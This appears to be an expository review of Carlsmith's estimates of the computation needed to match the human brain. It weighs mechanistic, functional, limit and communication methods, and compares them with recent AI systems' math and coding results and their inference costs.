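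Agrawal and Buice similarly argue in *Bounds on the computational complexity of neurons due to dendritic morphology* (2025) that dendrites have a limited number of nonlinear processes, which places a neuron between a simple threshold unit and a large deep network.

### A deep network for one neuron

The main evidence for a much higher figure comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They fed random patterns of input spikes to an existing, very detailed simulation of one pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict the simulated cell's voltage and output spikes, millisecond by millisecond.

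As a check, they first imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron, which needed a network with only one hidden unit. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to imitate the pyramidal cell, however deep or wide they were. A good fit required a convolutional network, which looks for patterns across a stretch of time. It had seven layers of 128 channels each and an AUC of 0.9911, which is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a randomly chosen millisecond without.

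Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. The current through these receptors lasts for tens of milliseconds and depends on the local voltage, so the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of nearby synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough to reproduce the neuron's behaviour.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs roughly 10 million multiplications per millisecond, each followed by an addition, which makes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one cell. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his range.

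Carlsmith finds this suggestive but doesn't treat it as strong evidence. The work was unpublished at the time, and he knew of no other results like it. The network had to predict voltages and individual spikes very precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require. A smaller network might also do the same job, as Beniaguev and colleagues said. To test whether the cell really has such abilities, they proposed teaching a living pyramidal neuron to classify handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that one could learn this. Carlsmith adds that needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane does not mean the hurricane can do what a supercomputer does.

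Multiplying by 10^11 is also questionable, because it treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Most neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have comparatively few synapses. Applying the network only to the 16 billion neurons of the cortex would give about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

### Later attempts to imitate the same cell

The journal *Neuron* published the study in 2021, which removed one of Carlsmith's doubts. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021), the network needed between five and eight layers. In *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, a 2021 forum discussion, one commenter thought people might be underestimating the computational power of brains by up to a thousandfold. Another replied that Cotra's forecasting framework doesn't assume anyone will simulate neurons. That is true,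 but Carlsmith's mechanistic method does rely on models of neurons, so the result matters more for his range than for Cotra's forecasts.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller model whose parts loosely correspond to those of a real neuron. It has a set of memory units that fade at different speeds, and a small neural network that updates them from the incoming spikes. On data from the same simulated cell, it passed an AUC of 0.991 with about 53,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network.

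A second version needed only about 8,000. It adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite, then applies the nonlinear step to the totals, much as Amodei assumes. This version needs information about which synapses are neighbours and is less accurate without it.

If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the 8,000-parameter version needs about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. For 10^11 neurons, that is roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure for the older network. For the cortex alone, it is about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The best evidence for an enormous compute budget therefore now supports an estimate not far above the range.

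The figure has not shrunk to Carlsmith's default of 10^15, though. Spieler and colleagues also fitted a plain integrate-and-fire model to the cell, and it reached an AUC of only 0.91, which means it ranked about 9% of the pairs of milliseconds wrongly, ten times as many as the better models. Accurate predictions needed between 10 and 20 memory units, far more than simple neuron models have. Imitating one cell can't show whether the brain's tasks depend on this extra accuracy.

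All of this concerns a rat neuron, and human neurons seem to be more complicated. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues trained the same three-layer network on simulations of 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal cells. They scored each cell's complexity from the network's errors, on a scale where 0 corresponds to an AUC of 0.999 and 1 to an AUC of 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22, which means the network ranked roughly twice as many pairs wrongly for the human cells. The differences came mainly from larger dendrites and stronger NMDA effects. The scores are a reason to expect that an accurate model of a human cell would need somewhat more compute than a model of a rat cell, but they don't show how much more.

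Complex neurons may also be useful, contrary to Christiano's suspicion. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) connected up to about a thousand of these model neurons and trained the networks on two tasks, adding spoken digits and predicting text. For a fixed number of parameters, neurons of intermediate complexity did best. On the text task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each when the number of parameters was quadrupled. So some complexity inside each neuron is worth the parameters it uses, at least for this kind of model. But a designer can also trade that complexity against the number of neurons, and a computer that matches the brain's performance needn't have the same balance of the two as the brain.

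### Other signals in the brain

Brain cells also communicate in ways that neither budget covers. Carlsmith accepts that some of these matter for task performance, but he doubts they would add much to a budget that already covers spikes and learning.

Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons. In zebrafish, some glia accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions aren't working and then change its behaviour. But one estimate puts a non-neuronal cell's energy use at about 3% of a neuron's, and many glial signals take seconds. Even if each glial cell took as much compute as a neuron, the total would only about double.

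Neuromodulators are chemicals that regulate groups of neurons. Many spread slowly by diffusion. Releasing one packet of a neuropeptide, a common type of neuromodulator, can take about 400 spikes. A slow signal to a large group should need less computation than a fast signal to a single cell, though Carlsmith doesn't claim this always holds.

Carlsmith's case for leaving out gap junctions, channels through which current flows directly from one neuron to another, is weaker. They are rarer than synapses and probably simple to model, but they act continuously, so a simulation may have to update them at every timestep. If timesteps are 1 ms and each synapse receives one spike a second, gap junctions would need to be about 1,000 times rarer than synapses to avoid using most of the computation. He leaves them out mainly because experts seem to treat their role as minor.

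### Why the range could be too low

Synapses, firing decisions and learning all get a high estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s, but the three ranges match partly because Carlsmith set them that way. He admits that his low and high choices are "neither principled nor fully independent". He started with 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse and noticed that 10 to 100 times as much would cover various complications.

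Carlsmith lists many reasons the true figure could be higher. The simplest is that synapses may need updating at every timestep. Another is that dendrites are complicated. Eric Jonas thought a neuron with active dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more compute than one that just adds up its inputs. Some circuits also depend on very fine timing, such as the owl's auditory system, where neurons respond to differences of less than 10 microseconds, a hundredth of a 1 ms timestep. Simulating the whole brain at that precision would take enormously more compute, but locating sounds is an unusual task.

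Evolution may have used every mechanism available, including chemical and analogue processes that cells carry out easily but digital computers need many operations to reproduce. Neuroscientists may also have missed complicated mechanisms because their tools can't detect them.

Carlsmith points out that these possibilities are correlated. If synapses do very complicated computation, dendrites probably do too, and if experts are wrong to prefer simple models in one case, they are probably wrong in others. This makes it less likely that at least one of the possibilities is right than if they were independent.

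### Why the range could be too high

Carlsmith tries out the mechanistic method on the V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it needs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the 10^14 it performs. Counting spikes and synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way.

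The analogy can't be used to estimate how large the error would be for the brain, because nobody knows which parts of the brain correspond to transistors. It also doesn't undermine the claim that a given amount of computing power is *enough*, since a computer that could model every transistor could still do everything the chip does. The bigger risk to that claim is that the model is too simple to do the tasks at all, which Carlsmith notes can also happen with this method.

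Carlsmith also considers leaving parts of the brain out of the estimate. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence. Leaving it out would cut the budget for firing decisions by about 80%, since that budget depends on the number of neurons, but would probably reduce the budget for synapses much less. He keeps the cerebellum because some of the brain's tasks, such as surgery or calligraphy, may well depend on it.

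Individual neurons may be the wrong unit, which is the possibility Carlsmith most wanted to investigate further. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use large groups of them to represent one quantity reliably. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A digital computer has no such noise and could perhaps store the ten variables directly, which might greatly reduce the computation needed. But an animal in an experiment usually does only a few things, and describing everything else the same neurons do may take many more variables.

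## Do the functional, limit and communication methods support the range?

Because the mechanistic method leaves so much uncertain, Carlsmith also tried the functional, limit and communication methods.

### The retina

The functional method needs a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Neuroscientists understand the retina, the thin sheet of neural tissue in the eye, unusually well. It sends its output through about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve.

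The roboticist Hans Moravec treated the retina as a detector of edges and motion. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, and he assumed ten detections a second for each ganglion cell. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gets:

10^6 cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec multiplied his retina estimate by 100,000, because the brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, and got 10^14 for the whole brain. In the 1980s he had scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he switched because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are too different to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

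More recent models predict the actual spikes of ganglion cells, and they need far more computation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on salamander cells responding to natural scenes. It uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s almost regardless of how many cells it predicts, because the cells share everything except the last layer. If it covers 2,500 cells, each takes about 10^7 FLOP/s, and the retina's million cells take 10^13. But a typical experiment covers only about ten cells, which would raise the retina's total to 2 × 10^15. Carlsmith uses the lower figure but says he is unsure how to choose the number of cells. For a network that Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate cells, he assumes no sharing and gets a total of 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

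The results for the whole brain depend on both the retina model and the basis for scaling:

| Scaling by | Brain relative to retina | Moravec (10^9) | Maheswaranathan (10^13) | Batty (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
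| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

Someone who accepts Carlsmith's main calculation, where synapses account for much of the computation, should probably use synapse counts to scale from the retina to the whole brain. With either of the newer retina models, the resulting estimate for the brain is above 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the mechanistic range. But the scaling factor depends on an estimate of a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith isn't sure where that number came from.

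The newer networks may also be much bigger than they need to be. The one for salamander cells uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process a black-and-white patch of 50 × 50 pixels. An image classifier running ten times a second uses about half as much on a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, and it has to recognise objects as well as find edges. Moravec's estimate may be too low, because it covers only the detection of edges and motion. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear. But Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if these extra functions took 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as detecting edges and motion.

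The differences between the retina and the rest of the brain could raise or lower the estimate. The retina changes less with experience and has fewer feedback connections, which suggests that the brain needs more computation per cell. Moravec argued that evolution probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision matters so much for survival. Carlsmith treats the newer models as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low.

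### The visual cortex

Image classifiers can also stand in for part of the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, and there is some evidence that the two have something in common. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a network trained to classify images to predict the spikes of neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1). The network accounted for about half of the explainable variance, more than earlier models of V1 did.

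Carlsmith starts from EfficientNet-B2, a classifier that includes the right label among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person. It uses 10^9 FLOPs per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so running the network at that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He then needs to estimate how much larger the network would have to be to classify images as well as people really do, and what share of the brain does this job.

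Whole-brain FLOP/s = 10^10 × increase in network size ÷ share of the brain

| Case | Increase in network size | Cortex doing the job | Share of the brain | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1 to 1% | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 100 | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01 to 0.1% | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1,000 | 1% of V1 | 0.003 to 0.03% | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

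Carlsmith calls his estimates of both numbers "very made-up". The network has to be larger because classifiers perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of images, process less detail than the eye and recognise fewer categories than people do, but nobody knows how much larger. He based the middle figure of 100 on the compute used by a larger classifier that generalises better, and chose the final factor of ten in the high case arbitrarily.

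The share of the brain is even harder to estimate, because the visual cortex does a lot besides naming objects. In mice, V1 neurons that respond to images also reflect the animal's movements. Carlsmith worries that asking what share a classifier covers may be like asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The estimate also depends on the task chosen. A network that locates the objects in a picture as well as naming them uses about 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, and starting from that network would move the middle case to between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^18.

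Carlsmith still takes the exercise as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low. An estimate well above 10^17 requires assuming that the classifier is at least 1,000 times too small for a task that uses only 1% of V1. That seems fairly extreme, given how easily researchers can find similarities between classifiers and the visual cortex.

Estimates from other tasks are lower. Eric Drexler's comparisons with speech recognition and translation systems give 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and Ray Kurzweil's comparison with a system that locates sounds gives 10^14. Carlsmith didn't check these estimates, which depend on the same guess about how much of the brain does the task.

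### The brain's energy supply

The limit method looks for a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, which most physicists accept, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of energy as heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. This limit is generous, since perhaps 40% of the energy goes to upkeep rather than signalling. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, got 1.6 × 10^22 because he used a lower minimum energy per bit.

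An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least as many bits as one number contains. A perfectly efficient computer running on 20 watts could therefore perform about 10^21 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Existing digital multiplier designs erase about 500 bits per multiplication, which lowers the maximum to 10^19 FLOP/s.

But these are limits on a computer that performs FLOPs, and the brain may work quite differently. To use them as a ceiling on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, we have to assume that a computer needs, on average, at most one FLOP for each bit the brain could erase. Carlsmith splits this into two assumptions, that the brain's smallest useful operation erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what that operation does.

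The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel both found this plausible. Kaplan thought that computing systems rarely do much with a bit before erasing it. Riedel pointed out that perception discards huge amounts of information. For example, trillions of photons hit your eye, but you only need to know whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right.

But computation doesn't have to erase bits. A computer can keep enough information to run each step backwards, and the extra time and memory this takes appear manageable. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano argues that Landauer's principle alone therefore gives no upper bound. For instance, if proteins could carry out large reversible matrix multiplications, those would be as useful for deep learning as ordinary ones.

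Sandberg's paper gives another reason for doubt. Using a simple neuron model that erases about one bit per spike, he estimates that the brain erases only about 10^11 bits per second. Even the low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 10^13 FLOP/s, is 100 FLOPs for each bit. If his estimate is roughly right, one FLOP per bit the brain actually erases is too few. The ceiling of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s could still hold, but only because the brain uses vastly more energy than Landauer's principle requires.

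The better arguments for an upper limit are based on the brain's inefficient use of energy. A typical spike in the cortex uses over ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Hardware that computes without erasing bits must be extraordinarily precise, whereas the brain is warm and noisy and has large components. Christiano was willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, its main fuel, to do anything as useful as a FLOP. The brain can use at most about 10^20 of these molecules per second, so at ten per FLOP, roughly 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough.

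Carlsmith finds these hardware arguments stronger and notes that they barely depend on Landauer's principle. He thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, partly because several of the experts were confident of this. One expert, Michael Frank, however, thought nearly reversible processes in the brain were possible. The limit is 70,000 times the top of the mechanistic range, so it is too high to test that range. It would not exclude the estimate of roughly 10^21 FLOP/s that comes from scaling up the deep network for a single neuron.

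### How information moves around the brain

A computer with too little capacity to move information leaves its processors idle, so a well-designed machine should balance communication and computation. The communication method assumes the same of the brain.

AI Impacts measures communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS). This benchmark times a computer as it searches a large random network of points joined by links, or edges. For the brain, neurons are the points and synapses are the links. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and gets 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight top supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* applies that ratio to the brain and gets about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

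AI Impacts considers TEPS a relatively independent check on estimates of computation. It seems much less independent of Carlsmith's estimate, because both start from the number of spikes through synapses per second. Carlsmith multiplies that number by 1 to 100, based on models of synapses, while AI Impacts multiplies it by 500 to 600, based on supercomputers. Their agreement therefore mostly reflects similar synapse counts and firing rates.

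The ratio of computation to communication is also doubtful. Christiano pointed out that older processors had a lower ratio than the graphics chips used for AI, and that applying the older processors' ratio to the brain would give very low estimates. The benchmark's network also has about 32 links per point, while each neuron has thousands.

Christiano's own version compares the brain with a V100 chip. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing of each spike matters to the millisecond, each spike carries about 10 bits. From this he estimates that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The V100 moves 10 times as much within the chip and 300 times as much on and off it. If we knew nothing else about the brain, it would be reasonable to guess that it also computes no more than a V100, which performs 10^14 FLOP/s.

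This argument gives quite different answers when based instead on the chip's memory or power use. Storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The brain's 20 watts would run only a fifteenth of one V100, or about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the communication method could prove useful, but he hadn't vetted either estimate and puts little weight on them.

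### The four methods compared

| Method | FLOP/s | Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 | Gets the most weight |
| Functional: Moravec's retina | 10^12 to 10^15 | Incomplete, but possibly a useful ballpark |
| Functional: network models of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 | Weak evidence for more than 10^17 |
| Functional: visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low |
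| Limit | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | Needing more than the highest figure is very unlikely |
| Communication: V100 | 10^14 or less | Not vetted |
| Communication: TEPS | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Not vetted |

The visual cortex estimates match the mechanistic range almost exactly, but this is a weak test because two of the inputs are made up and the range spans four orders of magnitude. The retina estimates could support almost any view. The other methods give the range some weak support and no strong evidence that it is far too low.

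### What AI systems can do now, and what they cost to run

In 2020 the functional method had to rely on systems that each had one narrow skill, but AI systems now perform some of the tasks Carlsmith chose as examples of what a brain can do. Besides the software problem and the *Nature* review, he listed getting a perfect score within six hours on a new exam from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

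The top human score in 2025 was 110 out of 120, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. AxiomProver, a system that writes computer-checkable proofs, solved all 12 problems, 8 of them within the exam time, as Axiom reports in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). General-purpose models can also solve these problems. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) mentions an agent that solved all 12 using Claude Opus 4.5, and Baudart and Lelarge (2026) report in *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* that Claude Opus 4.6 proved 10 on its own. *DeepSeek V4* (2026), an online summary of that DeepSeek model's results, lists a perfect 120.

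AI systems can also solve many complex software problems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a later DeepSeek model had a 74.2% pass rate on the software benchmark Deep-SWE and a rating of 3471 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. An earlier DeepSeek model with a rating of 3206 ranked 23rd among human competitors. The ability to review papers for *Nature* is harder to judge, because there is no answer key. Carlsmith wrote in a footnote that whether GPT-3 could already do this in 2020 was perhaps debatable, depending on one's opinion of peer review.

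DeepSeek publishes enough about its models to estimate what they cost to run. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each active parameter takes about one multiplication and one addition:

2 × 4.9 × 10^10 ≈ 10^11 FLOPs per token

V4-Pro needs about 10^12 FLOP/s to produce 10 tokens a second, which is faster than people talk. Producing 100 tokens a second takes 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of the mechanistic range, and reaching 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 10,000 tokens a second. This rule of thumb leaves out the computation for attention to earlier text, which adds to the total when the text is very long.

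Hard problems take a lot of tokens, though. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 6 to 8 million tokens for each of the first three problems, over two to three hours. If each AxiomProver token takes as much compute as a V4-Pro token, each problem took 5 × 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Solving all 12 within six hours at 7 million tokens each would take about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. This is below 10^15, but it would exceed 10^15 if the average problem took more than 18 million tokens.

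These figures support Carlsmith's claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough, because a working system shows directly how much computation is enough for its task, without a guess about what share of the brain does mathematics. But they provide little evidence about the mechanistic range, which concerns the computation needed to model the brain's own machinery. V4-Pro would need the same computation even if an adequate model of the brain took 10^20 FLOP/s.

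Carlsmith's claim also covers every cognitive task a brain can perform, and the computation that is enough for proofs and code might be too little for other tasks, such as learning a new job. V4-Pro's parameters stay fixed while it works, so the computation it uses to run includes none for the lasting changes a brain makes as it learns. Carlsmith allows as much computation for those changes as for the signals at synapses.
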